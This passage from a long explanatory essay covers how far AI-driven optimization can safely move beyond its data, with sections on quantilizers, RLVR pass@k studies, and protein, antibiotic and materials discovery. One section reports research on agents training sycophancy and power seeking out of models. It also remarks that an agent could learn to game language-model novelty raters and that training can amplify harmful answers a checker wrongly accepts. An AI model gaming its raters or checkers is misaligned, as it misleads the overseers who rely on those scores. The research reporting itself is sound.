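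These tests have known answers and give no credit for originality, so they favour caution. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model's top-scoring answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Some of the gain may therefore come from preferring answers in the expected format. A penalty of this kind could also push down a correct answer that was unlike anything in the training set.

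### The computing cost of quantilizing

A quantilizer also takes extra computing time. The simplest way to build one is to draw many answers from a base model and keep one of the best, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gains little. One bit of optimization halves the set of possible outcomes, so choosing from the top fraction q provides log₂(1/q) bits and takes about 1/q draws. Each further bit doubles the number of draws, so 10 bits take about 1,000 and 20 bits take about a million. The post concludes that a developer would probably get more capability by training a bigger model for longer.

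A commenter on the post agrees that the cost of selecting answers seems important, but suggests training a student model on the selected answers so that the developer needs to do the selection only once, not at every use. Another commenter describes feeding a model's own outputs back into its training, so that the work it treats as typical of a fairly good biologist gradually improves.

Repeating the selection could greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose that in each round a developer keeps the best 10% of answers and trains a student that copies them perfectly. After six rounds, the student draws from the top millionth of the original distribution. At 1,000 training answers a round, this takes 60,000 draws, whereas selecting 1,000 answers of that quality directly would take a billion. But both methods have the same bound on expected harm, a million times that of the base distribution,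 and an imperfect student might exceed even that. The post's author makes a similar objection to the feedback scheme, that a continuous path might lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

Constraining a model by discarding samples takes a lot of computation, which other constraints avoid. A KL penalty in training changes the model itself, so each later answer needs only one sample. In the bicycle test with six targets, keeping designs near the data took an extra 20 seconds, compared with 375 seconds for evaluating them.

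## How much new work can be done inside the region

Regenwetter and colleagues' program produced bicycle designs that stayed near the data and, by its own predictions, met targets that no recorded bicycle met. A support constraint applied to each part separately allows new combinations of tried parts, all of which a constraint on whole designs would forbid. How far a developer can trust those combinations depends on whether the parts affect one another.

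### Ten components with ten variants each

Suppose a machine has ten components and engineers can make each of them in ten variants, which gives ten billion possible machines. If each component adds a fixed amount to the machine's performance, whatever the other components are, then

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀),

and the engineers only need to learn what each of the 100 variants adds. With exact instruments, 91 tests are enough: one of a standard machine and 90 of machines that differ from it in one component. The best machine combines the best variant of every component, and it may differ from every machine they tested in nine or ten places.

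In *Functional Graphical Models*, Kuba, Uehara and colleagues (2024) work out when this reasoning is valid. They call two variables functionally independent if, with everything else fixed, the effect of changing one doesn't depend on the value of the other. For a smooth function, this means the mixed second derivative is zero. They draw a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two that are not independent. A clique is a group of points that are all joined to each other. Under a mild condition, the function is a sum of pieces, one for each of the largest cliques.

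The data then need to contain the best setting of each clique, but these settings don't all have to appear in the same design. In one of their examples, the value is −(x₁ − 1)² − (x₂ − 2)², which is highest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The data contain designs with x₁ near 1 and others with x₂ near 2, but none with both. A program that learns the two terms separately can still find the best design.

Kuba and colleagues measure coverage by how many times more probable a setting could become than it was in the data. If the engineers' data are spread evenly over all ten billion machines, this factor is ten billion for a whole machine but only 10 for a single component. If components interact in pairs, the factor is 100.

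Pessimism doesn't provide this benefit, because trusting a new combination requires knowing how its parts act. A program that assumes nothing about structure and gives every untested design the worst possible value can only return the best design in its dataset. In the machine example, Kuba and colleagues' analysis implies that a pessimistic method without structure is still subject to a factor of ten billion.

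The data must also vary the parts separately. If one variant of the motor always came with one variant of the gearbox, nobody could tell how much each contributed to the result. The bound on the loss therefore includes a factor of √(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the highest correlation between the contributions of two cliques. This factor is 2 when σ is 0.75 and 10 when σ is 0.99, and when σ is 1 the bound gives no guarantee.

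### A clash between two components

Suppose the standard machine scores 0 and the best variant of each component adds 1 point, so the engineers predict a score of 10 for the machine that has all ten best variants. But the best variants of the third and seventh components lower the score by 15 points when they are used together, so the real score is −5. The engineers could not have learned this from their 91 tests, because none of the tested machines had both variants.

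A check on random machines would probably be reassuring too, because the prediction is exactly right for the 99% that don't contain both of the clashing variants. But the optimizer is certain to choose a machine from the other 1%, because each variant looks best on its own. Testing every part therefore leaves the same weakness as testing a region on average. Engineers who know about the clash can go back to the standard variant for one of the two components and score 9.

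Allowing for interactions requires more data, though often far less than testing every machine:

| Interactions the engineers allow for | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| None | 91 |
| One known pair of components | 172 |
| Every pair | 3,736 |
| Every pair and every group of three | 91,216 |
| Any interaction at all | 10 billion |

A known interaction between two components therefore adds 81 numbers, but an unsuspected one can ruin the design. Kuba and colleagues propose a way to find interactions in existing data. Their program rescales the inputs to follow a standard bell curve, multiplies two inputs by the design's value, and averages the result over the dataset. If the average is close to zero, it treats the two inputs as independent. They acknowledge that this inference may fail, since an interaction that helps in half of the cases and hurts in the other half can average out to zero.

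They tested the method on simulated problems with 11 to 41 variables, which interacted in overlapping groups of three. It found better designs than several alternatives, including the conservative objective models of Trabucco and colleagues, and its advantage grew with the number of variables. The problems had the kind of structure that the method looks for, so the results show that such structure is worth using where it exists, but not how common it is. Fannjiang and Listgarten's evidence that interactions within proteins are sparse is more encouraging, though it varies by property.

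If the validated region includes every combination of familiar parts, it includes harmful combinations as well as useful ones. For example, bleach and ammonia are both ordinary household cleaners, but they give off toxic gas when mixed.

### Combinations of treatments

Doctors often have records of many single treatments but few of any particular combination. If a doctor can give or withhold each of ten drugs, there are 1,024 possible combinations. In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) estimate the value of a combination by adding up a value for each drug. Each drug's value may depend on the patient's whole condition, but not on the other drugs. The program therefore has to learn 11 numbers for each condition instead of 1,024.

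The sum is exact if the treatment works like several separate processes running in parallel, meaning that each drug acts on its own aspect of the patient's condition, the benefits add up, and the policy chooses each drug based only on the aspect that drug acts on. Tang and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, and give an example in which the sum is exact although none of them holds.

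The paper uses a problem with two choices to show what happens when effects are wrongly assumed to add up. Suppose that giving neither of two drugs has a value of 0, giving either one alone has a value of 1, and giving both has a value of only 0.5 because they interfere. With equal numbers of records for all four options, the best-fitting sum assigns 0.375 to neither drug, 0.625 to each drug alone and 0.875 to both. The program therefore recommends both, and the patient gets 0.5 instead of 1. More records wouldn't help, because the data already cover every option and the error comes from assuming that the drugs' effects add up.

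If the drugs reinforced each other and had a value of 3 together, the fitted sum would assign 2.75 to both and at most 1.25 to anything else. Those values are also wrong, but the method would still correctly recommend giving both drugs. Tang and colleagues find that wrong values still lead to the right recommendation in a wide range of cases, particularly when an interaction has the same direction as the drugs' separate effects. A pharmacologist who knows only the direction of an interaction may therefore be able to judge whether the method is safe to use. They report that when data were limited, the method produced better policies than treating each combination as unrelated to the others, both on a simulator and on real clinical records.

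### Joining recorded routes

Plans can also be new combinations of old parts. Suppose one log records a robot's trip from its dock through a corridor to a lift, and another records a trip from a kitchen through the same corridor to an office. A planner can join the first half of the first trip to the second half of the second and send a robot from the dock to the office, a trip that nobody recorded. If a journey has ten legs and the logs contain ten ways to complete each, those 100 recorded legs can be combined into ten billion routes.

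This works if what happens after the corridor depends only on the robot's state there, not on how it arrived. Kidambi and colleagues' planner can join routes this way because it marks individual pairs of state and action as known, rather than whole routes. That may help explain why it did much better than the policy that gathered its data.

The join fails if the logs leave out something that matters. The robot from the kitchen may have reached the corridor with a full battery, and the one from the dock with an almost empty battery. A planner whose records contain only positions treats the two robots as being in the same state and sends the second on a trip it can't finish. Similarly, a second drug may be safe for a patient whose blood pressure is normal without treatment, but not for one whose pressure is normal because of yesterday's drug. If the records include the battery level or the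 earlier drug, they show that nobody has tried the second step from that state. But the more detail each state includes, the fewer records match it.

Kuba and colleagues point out another difference between routes and machines. A route's total reward is the sum of the rewards from its steps, so part of the structure is known in advance. But while an engineer can choose every component of a machine, a planner chooses only actions and has to accept the situations that follow, and can't put together the ten best legs if no action leads from the end of one to the start of the next.

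### Whether training adds answers or only reliability

Developers of language models can directly measure what lies inside the region. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The model before this training is the base policy. If the trained model solves questions that the base policy couldn't solve in thousands of attempts, training has taken it beyond the base policy's practical reach. Otherwise, training has only made existing abilities more reliable.

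The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k answers is correct. In 2025 several groups found that RLVR-trained models do better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models often catch up or overtake them when both get many. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by Yue and colleagues, is one of the papers that present this as evidence that RLVR mostly works within what the base model can already do.

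*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, since revised) compares the two models question by question. Because a language model's support includes practically every text, the paper defines *empirical support* as the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in n attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability s, a question enters this set with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

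A question outside the set may still be within the model's ability. After 8,192 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about one in 2,700. If an answer had a one in 10,000 chance of appearing on each attempt, as rare as move 37, there would be about a 44% chance of not seeing it in 8,192 attempts.

For models of up to 7 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues mostly allowed 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each question on science, coding, logic or facts. They allowed the 14-billion-parameter models half as many. In the table, "gained" means that only the trained model solved the question, and "lost" means that only the base model did.

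| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The same was true of a 1-billion-parameter model given 256 attempts per question, which gained 83 and lost 104, and of a model that also reads images, which gained 3 and lost 4. Some of this turnover must be chance, because an unchanged model tested twice would get some rarely solved questions right only the first time and others only the second. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it is a poor explanation for 48 gains against 175 losses.

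The gains in reliability were much larger. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, in which connected points must have different colours, the base model solved 12% on the first attempt and ProRL solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them. On a set of dice problems, the base model solved none on the first attempt and needed 8,192 attempts to solve them all, while ProRL solved 18% on the first attempt and all of them within 32.

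Whether such a change counts as new depends on how hard the answers are to check. A program can check 8,192 answers about dice with little computation. A laboratory that had to synthesize and test each candidate drug might never find the right one with the base model, but could easily find it with the trained model, which gives correct answers more reliably.

### Answers that training makes harder to find

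Training also stopped the model from finding some solutions it could find before. On puzzles that involve counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. On problems about powers of numbers, the base model solved everything within 32 attempts, while ProRL solved 90% within eight attempts and no more within 1,024.

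A KL penalty wouldn't cause these losses by itself. Wu and colleagues work out what ideal training would do when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty is KL/β. If the base model answers a question correctly with probability c, the trained model does so with probability

e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c).

The odds of a correct answer are therefore e^β times as high as before. If the original chance c is one in 10,000 and β is 9.2, the chance rises to 50%. The reward doesn't distinguish between correct answers to a question, so they all become more likely by the same factor. An original proof stays as rare relative to routine proofs as it was.

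Real training departs from this ideal because it uses a limited number of samples, and a change that helps with one question can hurt with another. Wu and colleagues followed one training run with DAPO, a common RLVR method, on a set of olympiad problems. After 30 steps the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22. After 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61, and its success rate with 256 attempts had fallen from 88% to 80%.

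Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, can preserve more of the base model's ability to solve problems over many attempts than DAPO does. The group compared the two methods starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same set of problems. Given 256 attempts, the fine-tuned models solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six tests, while DAPO's solved fewer on four. On a test called Minerva, DAPO led by 41% to 36% at the first attempt, but fine-tuning led by 67% to 55% after 256. A developer who wants one dependable answer might prefer DAPO, while one who plans to search through many answers might prefer fine-tuning.

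*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests one cause of the losses. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" can start a new line of reasoning, but they have a low probability at many points in a text. When they appear in a wrong answer, training makes them rarer still, until the model almost stops using them at those points. Rewarding randomness in general made training collapse sooner, because it also encouraged irrelevant words.

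Their remedy is also a kind of support constraint. At each point in the text, the program ignores words less than 2% as probable as the most likely one, on the assumption that they are noise, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then adds a penalty when training would push the probability of one of the remaining rare words towards zero. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.2% on five mathematics tests, 2.7 points above the best earlier method, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 3,000 steps. Those averages measure accuracy, so they can't show whether the models found answers that their base models would have missed. They do suggest that a constraint that protects rare options, instead of penalising them, can help a system keep exploring.

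### Moving the reference and combining skills

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training can expand what a model is able to solve. They think base models catch up mainly in fields where their earlier training was good, and that RLVR can add much more elsewhere. Four of them later co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so the two papers don't come from opposing camps.

ProRL includes a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. By Wu and colleagues' formula, a penalty with e^β = 10 lets the odds of a correct answer rise tenfold. With a fixed reference, an answer that starts at one in a million can reach only about one in 100,000. If the developers reset the reference each time the odds have risen tenfold, the answer's probability can reach 50% after six rounds. The increases multiply over the rounds, as they do with repeated selection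 by a quantilizer. The odds of a harmful answer that the checker wrongly accepted would rise in the same way.

A reset helps only if training finds the answer. Huang and colleagues, for example, sampled eight answers to a question at a time, so a one-in-a-million answer would turn up about once in 125,000 groups. Training has to make such an answer more likely indirectly, through what the model learns from other answers and easier questions.

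Combining skills is one way this could happen. Suppose a puzzle requires 20 correct decisions in a row, and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the puzzle about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on easier puzzles raises its accuracy on each decision to 99%, it will solve the puzzle 82% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. This is coverage by parts applied to skills instead of components, and it also fails if the skills interfere with each other.

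Some of ProRL's gains fit this explanation. On graph-colouring puzzles with 20 points, the base model solved practically none at the first attempt and ProRL solved 88%. Even with 4,096 attempts, the base model reached only 90%, while ProRL reached 100% with eight. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that combining partly reliable skills explains such cases, but they don't test this. The base model's success rate was still rising at 4,096 attempts, so it might have caught up eventually.

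They suggest a second explanation, that training taught the model to write answers in the form the checker expects. ProRL had trained on data from the same collection of puzzles, and the base model often gave usable answers in the wrong notation. The group corrected for this before comparing the two models, for instance by converting fractions and removing stray spaces. Any remaining mismatches would make training appear to have added more than it did.

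### From small models to frontier systems

The question-by-question comparisons cover models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models kept more of their base models' abilities. The 14-billion-parameter models could still solve about 99% of the questions their base models had solved, against 93% for the second version of ProRL. But they solved very few new ones, partly because few were left to solve. The base model for the 7-billion-parameter AceReason had already solved all but 107 of 1,547 mathematics questions, so losses were easier to detect than gains.

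The base models had also already been exposed to reasoning training. ProRL began from a small model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with reinforcement learning, so the baseline may already have included some of what reinforcement learning can add. Frontier developers also use more computing power and different training methods, many of them unpublished. The comparisons are good evidence that several public recipes mainly improved reliability in small models, but weak evidence of a limit that applies to RLVR in general.

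OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 can't settle the question either, because they don't show how often the base model would have found the same proofs given enough attempts. Measuring that would require running the base model thousands of times on each problem. Wu and colleagues would also expect the outcome to depend on how capable the base model is, since they think RLVR is unlikely to give advanced reasoning to a model as weak as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019.

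### A filter that rejects familiar ideas

A system that can produce unusual ideas may not do so unless someone asks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using AI agents that carry out research. Each agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a way to train a particular fault out of a small language model, ran the training for about 30 minutes and received a score based on several benchmarks. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

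Left to themselves, the agents mostly stayed close to well-known methods. For sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search for these two faults with one change. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the web for earlier work and rated how surprising each proposal was on a scale from 1 to 100. An agent could train only with proposals that scored above 60. A rejection used up one round, but the agent could submit as many new proposals as it liked.

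| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of human researchers' ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty of the winning method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Effect of the filter on the benchmark score | Better | About the same |
| Effect of the filter in a separate audit | Worse | Much better |

In the audit, another AI system held open-ended conversations of one, three or five turns with the trained model and tried to provoke the fault. Nobody had used the audit to choose the methods. The novel method was far safer than the ordinary one on power seeking at every conversation length. On sycophancy, it was worse than the ordinary method and barely better than no training, although it had won on the benchmarks.

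Novelty therefore didn't reduce performance on the measure the agents were optimizing, but in one of the two cases the improvement didn't carry over to a different measure. With only two faults and one filtered search for each, the experiment can't show which outcome is more common. The novelty ratings came from language models, so an agent that keeps submitting proposals might learn to produce what those models rate as novel rather than what is new. As a partial safeguard, the final novelty figures averaged the ratings of three models, though one of the three had also done the filtering.

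The same language model wrote every proposal, and the filter added no ideas. This suggests that the earlier proposals were conventional because of the model's usual habits, not the limits of its ability. Giving the agents varied starting points had a much weaker effect. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea for making a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Their proposals were more varied at first than those of a team that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams that received no human ideas finished with the highest average score.

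Restricting the kind of training method reduced performance much more than restricting familiarity did. In the sycophancy task, agents with no restriction closed 26.4% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning closed 4.5%, although they could build any training data and proposed more methods than any other team. Further search within that limit gained little, but also allowing them to penalize divergence from a frozen copy of the model raised the figure to 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single search on one small model.

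The best unrestricted method combined two known techniques. It adjusted a model's internal signals to make its answers less sycophantic, then trained the original model to imitate the adjusted one. The filter led to ideas that were less obvious than this, but they still scored only in the sixties on the judges' scale for surprise. Scores in that range correspond to a non-obvious synthesis or a new component made from known ingredients, while a new mechanism would have scored at least 81.

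## How far from existing data useful molecules and materials lie

Chen and colleagues had to rely on language models to rate how surprising each idea was. With molecules and materials, researchers can measure how far a discovery lay from what people already knew, and check how well models predict at that distance. A support constraint would exclude few useful discoveries if most of them lie close to existing data, but many if most lie far away. The answer depends partly on how distance is measured, because a discovery can be far from existing data by one measure and close by another.

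### Mutations, fingerprints and matching crystals

Biologists usually measure how far a protein is from a natural one by counting its mutations, the positions where their amino acids differ. GB1, a fragment of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies, has 56 amino acids, so a version with 50 mutations keeps about a tenth of the natural sequence.

Chemists compare small molecules by their fingerprints, which are lists of the small groups of atoms in each molecule. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one molecule has 40 groups, another has 30 and they share 20, their similarity is 20/50, or 0.4. The measure gives every group the same weight, so two molecules can score low and still share the part responsible for their activity.

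To compare two crystals, a program overlays their repeating units and checks whether the atoms coincide within some tolerance. Crystals with the same arrangement of atoms but different elements, such as sodium chloride and potassium chloride, share a prototype. A new compound can therefore have a known prototype.

These measures all compare inputs. Researchers can also compare outputs by checking whether a property value, such as a molecule's density, lies outside the range of values in the data.

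### Ten mutations from natural GB1

Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, used models to design versions of the protein GB1 at increasing distances from the training data, then made and tested them. (The journal version is Freschlin, Fahlberg and colleagues, 2024.) The models had learned from an earlier laboratory study that measured nearly all versions with one or two mutations. The team took 41 designs from each of eight models at each of six distances, from 5 to 50 mutations, or about 2,000 in all. They tested whether each protein reached the surface of a yeast cell, which unfolded proteins tend not to do, and whether it bound to antibodies.

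At 5 and 10 mutations, nearly all the designs from the two simplest models bound better than natural GB1. Success fell sharply after that. The team then retested 20 designs individually:

| Mutations | Designs retested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 5 | All bound better than natural GB1 |
| 20 | 5 | Binding weaker than natural GB1 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 9 reached the cell surface at least as well as natural GB1, but none had bound in the first screen |

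The team chose these 20 because they looked interesting in the first screen, so the counts aren't success rates. They do show that proteins can fold much further from the data than they can function, and that improvements stop even closer to the data. One protein with 40 mutations reached the surface at over twice the natural level and is predicted to have a completely new fold. It might suit a designer who wanted a new structure, but it doesn't bind antibodies.

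Even the designs with 5 to 10 mutations were only a limited improvement. They gave a stronger signal than natural GB1, but the concentration at which they bind did not differ significantly. Fahlberg and colleagues think the designs release the antibody more slowly, and that the original measurements had captured slow release rather than binding strength. If so, the models improved the property the data had measured, which was not quite the property people wanted.

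Ten mutations is five times as many as any training example had, but these designs were close to the data in another sense, because they were new combinations of measured mutations. Every mutation that the two simplest models chose was beneficial on its own, and the data covered nearly all single mutations. Random changes would have done much worse. *How far can you go?*, a review of how well people can extrapolate enzyme activity, notes that about half of all first mutations make a protein less fit. On the simplest view, only 1/2ⁿ of the versions with n mutations would then be better, or about one in 1,000 at ten mutations. The review calls this view too pessimistic, because mutations that do harm separately can help together. But a model that only adds up separate effects would miss those combinations.

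Farther from the data, real networks had the same problem as the grower's fitted curve. Fahlberg and colleagues trained 100 copies of one network on the same data, starting from different random settings. Their predictions were similar within two mutations of natural GB1, but beyond that they diverged and became implausibly extreme. The team then combined the copies by taking either their median prediction or the value that 95% of them exceeded. Both methods produced better binders than single networks of the same kind.

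Using the low prediction is a form of pessimism, and it produced the most distant design that still worked, a protein with 20 mutations that bound much more weakly than natural GB1. Pessimism therefore did not keep this search close to natural GB1. It made the search more reliable at intermediate distances, but the median did about as well, so much of the benefit may have come from averaging.

Testing models near the existing data was also a poor way to choose one for designing proteins further away. The team checked its models on a separate dataset of protein variants with up to four mutations. The more complex networks predicted those well, but tended to do worse than the simple ones at designing proteins with 5, 10 or 20 mutations.

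### Combining mutations and beating nature

GB1 may be an unusually easy protein. *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* compares two kinds of prediction across several proteins. When models trained on single mutations ranked versions with several mutations, the average rank correlation was above 0.75 for most methods, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. When models trained only on versions worse than the natural protein ranked the better ones, the correlation was below 0.3 for most datasets. GB1 was the exception, with a correlation of at least 0.55 for every model trained on its data.

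The suggested reason is that the ways to break a protein differ from the ways to improve it. If so, a developer can usually trust a model to combine known mutations but not to identify a protein better than any yet measured. A support constraint that counts mutations would treat two designs with five mutations alike, even if one was a safe combination and the other got its high score from an effect not seen in any measured protein.

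How far a model can go from existing data also differs between related proteins. *Machine Learning*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*, describes experiments by Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues on three green fluorescent proteins from distantly related species. Networks were better at generating working versions of one protein than of the other two. A boundary that was right for the first protein would therefore have been too generous for the others, and counting mutations would not have revealed this. Laboratories can partly get around this problem by testing in rounds. CABBI (2025), a US bioenergy research centre, reports gains of 16-fold to 90-fold in the activity or selectivity of two enzymes after four rounds, with fewer than 500 variants of each.

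### A binder for an untried target

Models that learn from all known proteins, rather than from variants of one, can design proteins with no natural starting point. Lee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, used such a model, Prompteina, to design proteins that bind to GM2A, a human protein implicated in a hereditary disease. Nobody had reported a binder for GM2A designed from scratch, and an earlier attempt had produced none. A language-model agent read about the target and wrote descriptions of possible binders, and Prompteina generated proteins to match them. The team tested 89 designs, and nine bound to GM2A. The strongest had an apparent dissociation constant of 107 nanomolar, the concentration at which it occupies half of the target.

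The target was new, but binding was a familiar task because Prompteina had trained on 1.8 million protein structures with captions that describe, among other things, where proteins touch each other. Fannjiang and Listgarten explain that binding suits this approach because designers who know in detail what the bound pair should look like only need a sequence that folds into the right shape. They usually can't do the same for an enzyme, because nobody knows precisely enough how its structure affects the speed of a reaction. The nine binders are therefore good evidence that designers can reach new structures and new targets, but no evidence about new kinds of reaction.

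### Property values outside the training range

Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, measured how much accuracy models lose when they predict unusual values of small molecules' properties. They took ten properties that chemists can calculate from quantum mechanics, such as density and heat capacity. For each one, they removed the molecules with the rarest values, most of them very high or very low, and trained models on the rest. They tested more than 150 combinations of model and property, and no model did well on every property. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on the removed molecules as on ordinary ones.

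The size of the loss depended on the property and how the model represented a molecule. The table gives average errors for models that use the positions of atoms and for models that read a molecule as a line of text. Each row has its own unit.

| Property | Atom positions: ordinary values | Atom positions: rare values | Text: ordinary values | Text: rare values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
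| Heat of formation | 11.1 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 99.7 |
| Dipole moment | 0.37 | 2.28 | 0.71 | 2.77 |
| Energy gap between electron levels | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.032 |

With atom positions as input, the error for density only doubled, while the error for the energy gap grew nearly sixfold. The team suspects that no model extrapolates well on properties like the energy gap because none represents a molecule's electrons explicitly. If that is right, how far a model can extrapolate depends on whether its inputs contain the cause of the property, and a developer might extend that range with better physics rather than more examples.

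Developers of chemical language models first train them on huge collections of molecules without property labels. For the three models that Antoniuk and colleagues checked, this reduced the error on ordinary molecules by 12% to 35% but made almost no difference to the error on the removed ones. Training first on a different property helped when the two properties were strongly correlated but hurt when they were only weakly related. A laboratory with few measurements of the property it wants might therefore widen its model's range by first training it on plentiful measurements of a closely related property.

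Many models grouped the removed molecules together but gave them values near the edge of the training range. For example, a molecule with a record density might get a prediction close to the highest density in the training data. Such underestimates are less dangerous than the grower's overestimate. But BOOM tests models on molecules that chemists had already listed, not on ones that an optimizer chose for their high predictions, so it probably understates the danger of an unrestricted search.

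### Antibiotics unlike known antibiotics

In 2020 Stokes, Yang and colleagues reported the discovery of halicin in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*. They tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli*, and 120 stopped it growing. They trained a neural network on these results and used it to rank about 6,000 molecules from a library of drugs and drug candidates. One of the top-ranked molecules was halicin, which other researchers had studied as a possible diabetes treatment. Its fingerprint similarity to metronidazole, an older antibiotic, is only about 0.21. But both molecules have a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) attached to a five-atom ring, so the score understates how similar they are.

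The team next searched a catalogue of over 107 million molecules and tested 23 that scored well and had a similarity below 0.4 to every known antibiotic. Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues went further in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), using programs to build new molecules against gonorrhoea or *Staphylococcus aureus*, either from a promising fragment or with no fixed starting point.

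| Molecules | Tested | Active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set, 2020 | 2,335 | 120 | 5% |
| Top-ranked from the drug library, 2020 | 99 | 51 | 52% |
| Catalogue, unlike known antibiotics, 2020 | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Newly generated, 2025 | 24 | 7 | 29% |

The hit rate falls over the last three rows but stays far above the 5% in the original set. The comparison is rough because the samples are small and the two teams used different bacteria and standards. Still, if hit rates collapsed as soon as a search moved beyond known antibiotics, the rates in the last two rows should be much lower. Two of the 2025 molecules also reduced infections in mice. According to MIT's announcement, one of them interacts with a bacterial protein that is a new drug target.

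These results don't show that the models worked far outside their data. Both teams looked for molecules unlike known *antibiotics*, but the support includes every molecule in the training set, most of which aren't antibiotics. A molecule can be unlike any known antibiotic and still resemble several molecules that a laboratory has tested. Restricting the search to molecules near approved antibiotics would have ruled out the 2025 molecules, but restricting it to those near any tested molecule might have allowed some of them.

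Synthesis was a tighter limit than prediction. According to MIT's announcement, the team tried to have about 170 generated molecules made, and chemists managed only 24. Nobody has been able to test the other 146 or so, which may include excellent antibiotics.

### Record materials and familiar crystals

In *Can machine learning find extraordinary materials?* (2020), Kauwe, Graser and colleagues tested whether models can recognize a record material. They used six calculated properties, including stiffness and heat conduction, trained models only on materials from the bottom 99%, and had them look for the top 1%. The models found about three quarters of those materials, and typically more than half of their picks were right. This fits the pattern in BOOM, where models could identify extreme molecules but could not predict how extreme they were. That may be enough for a laboratory that will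 test its candidates anyway. But the candidates again came from a list of existing compounds, so the result is weak evidence about materials that an optimizer invents.

Tests that remove types of material from the training data, instead of ranges of property values, can look harder than they are. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, published in 2025, Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran over 700 tests in which the training data lacked, for example, every compound of a certain element. Even simple models did well on most of them, because most of the missing compounds still lay within the region the training data covered, as measured by the features the models used. A compound of an absent element can closely resemble compounds of neighbouring elements in the periodic table. In the tests where the missing compounds lay outside that region, models did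 badly, and larger training sets helped little or made them worse.

This finding weakens claims that models extrapolate, since many of the successes were interpolation. It also means that a material people would call new may already be inside the region where a model is reliable, which helps the case for keeping AI inside that region.

How far the crystals found by DeepMind's GNoME project lie from existing data depends on the definition of new. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.2 million crystal structures more stable than those known before, of which about 381,000 remained stable when all were compared with one another. (A crystal is stable if it can't lower its energy by separating into other compounds.) Other laboratories had already made 736 of the structures independently. Many candidates came from swapping elements in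 known crystals, which keeps them near existing data. The team also counted over 45,500 new prototypes, against about 8,000 in an earlier database, so some of the novelty went beyond swapping elements.

Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, disputed GNoME's achievement in 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They found scant evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once. Many entries were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that make them impractical to use. Both sides can be right, because GNoME's compounds don't exactly match known ones, and some have new structural prototypes, but the search selected only for stability. The project shows that a model can find hundreds of thousands of probably stable compounds near known ones. It doesn't show how many of them are useful, or whether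 the best materials lie further away.

### A find in an existing database

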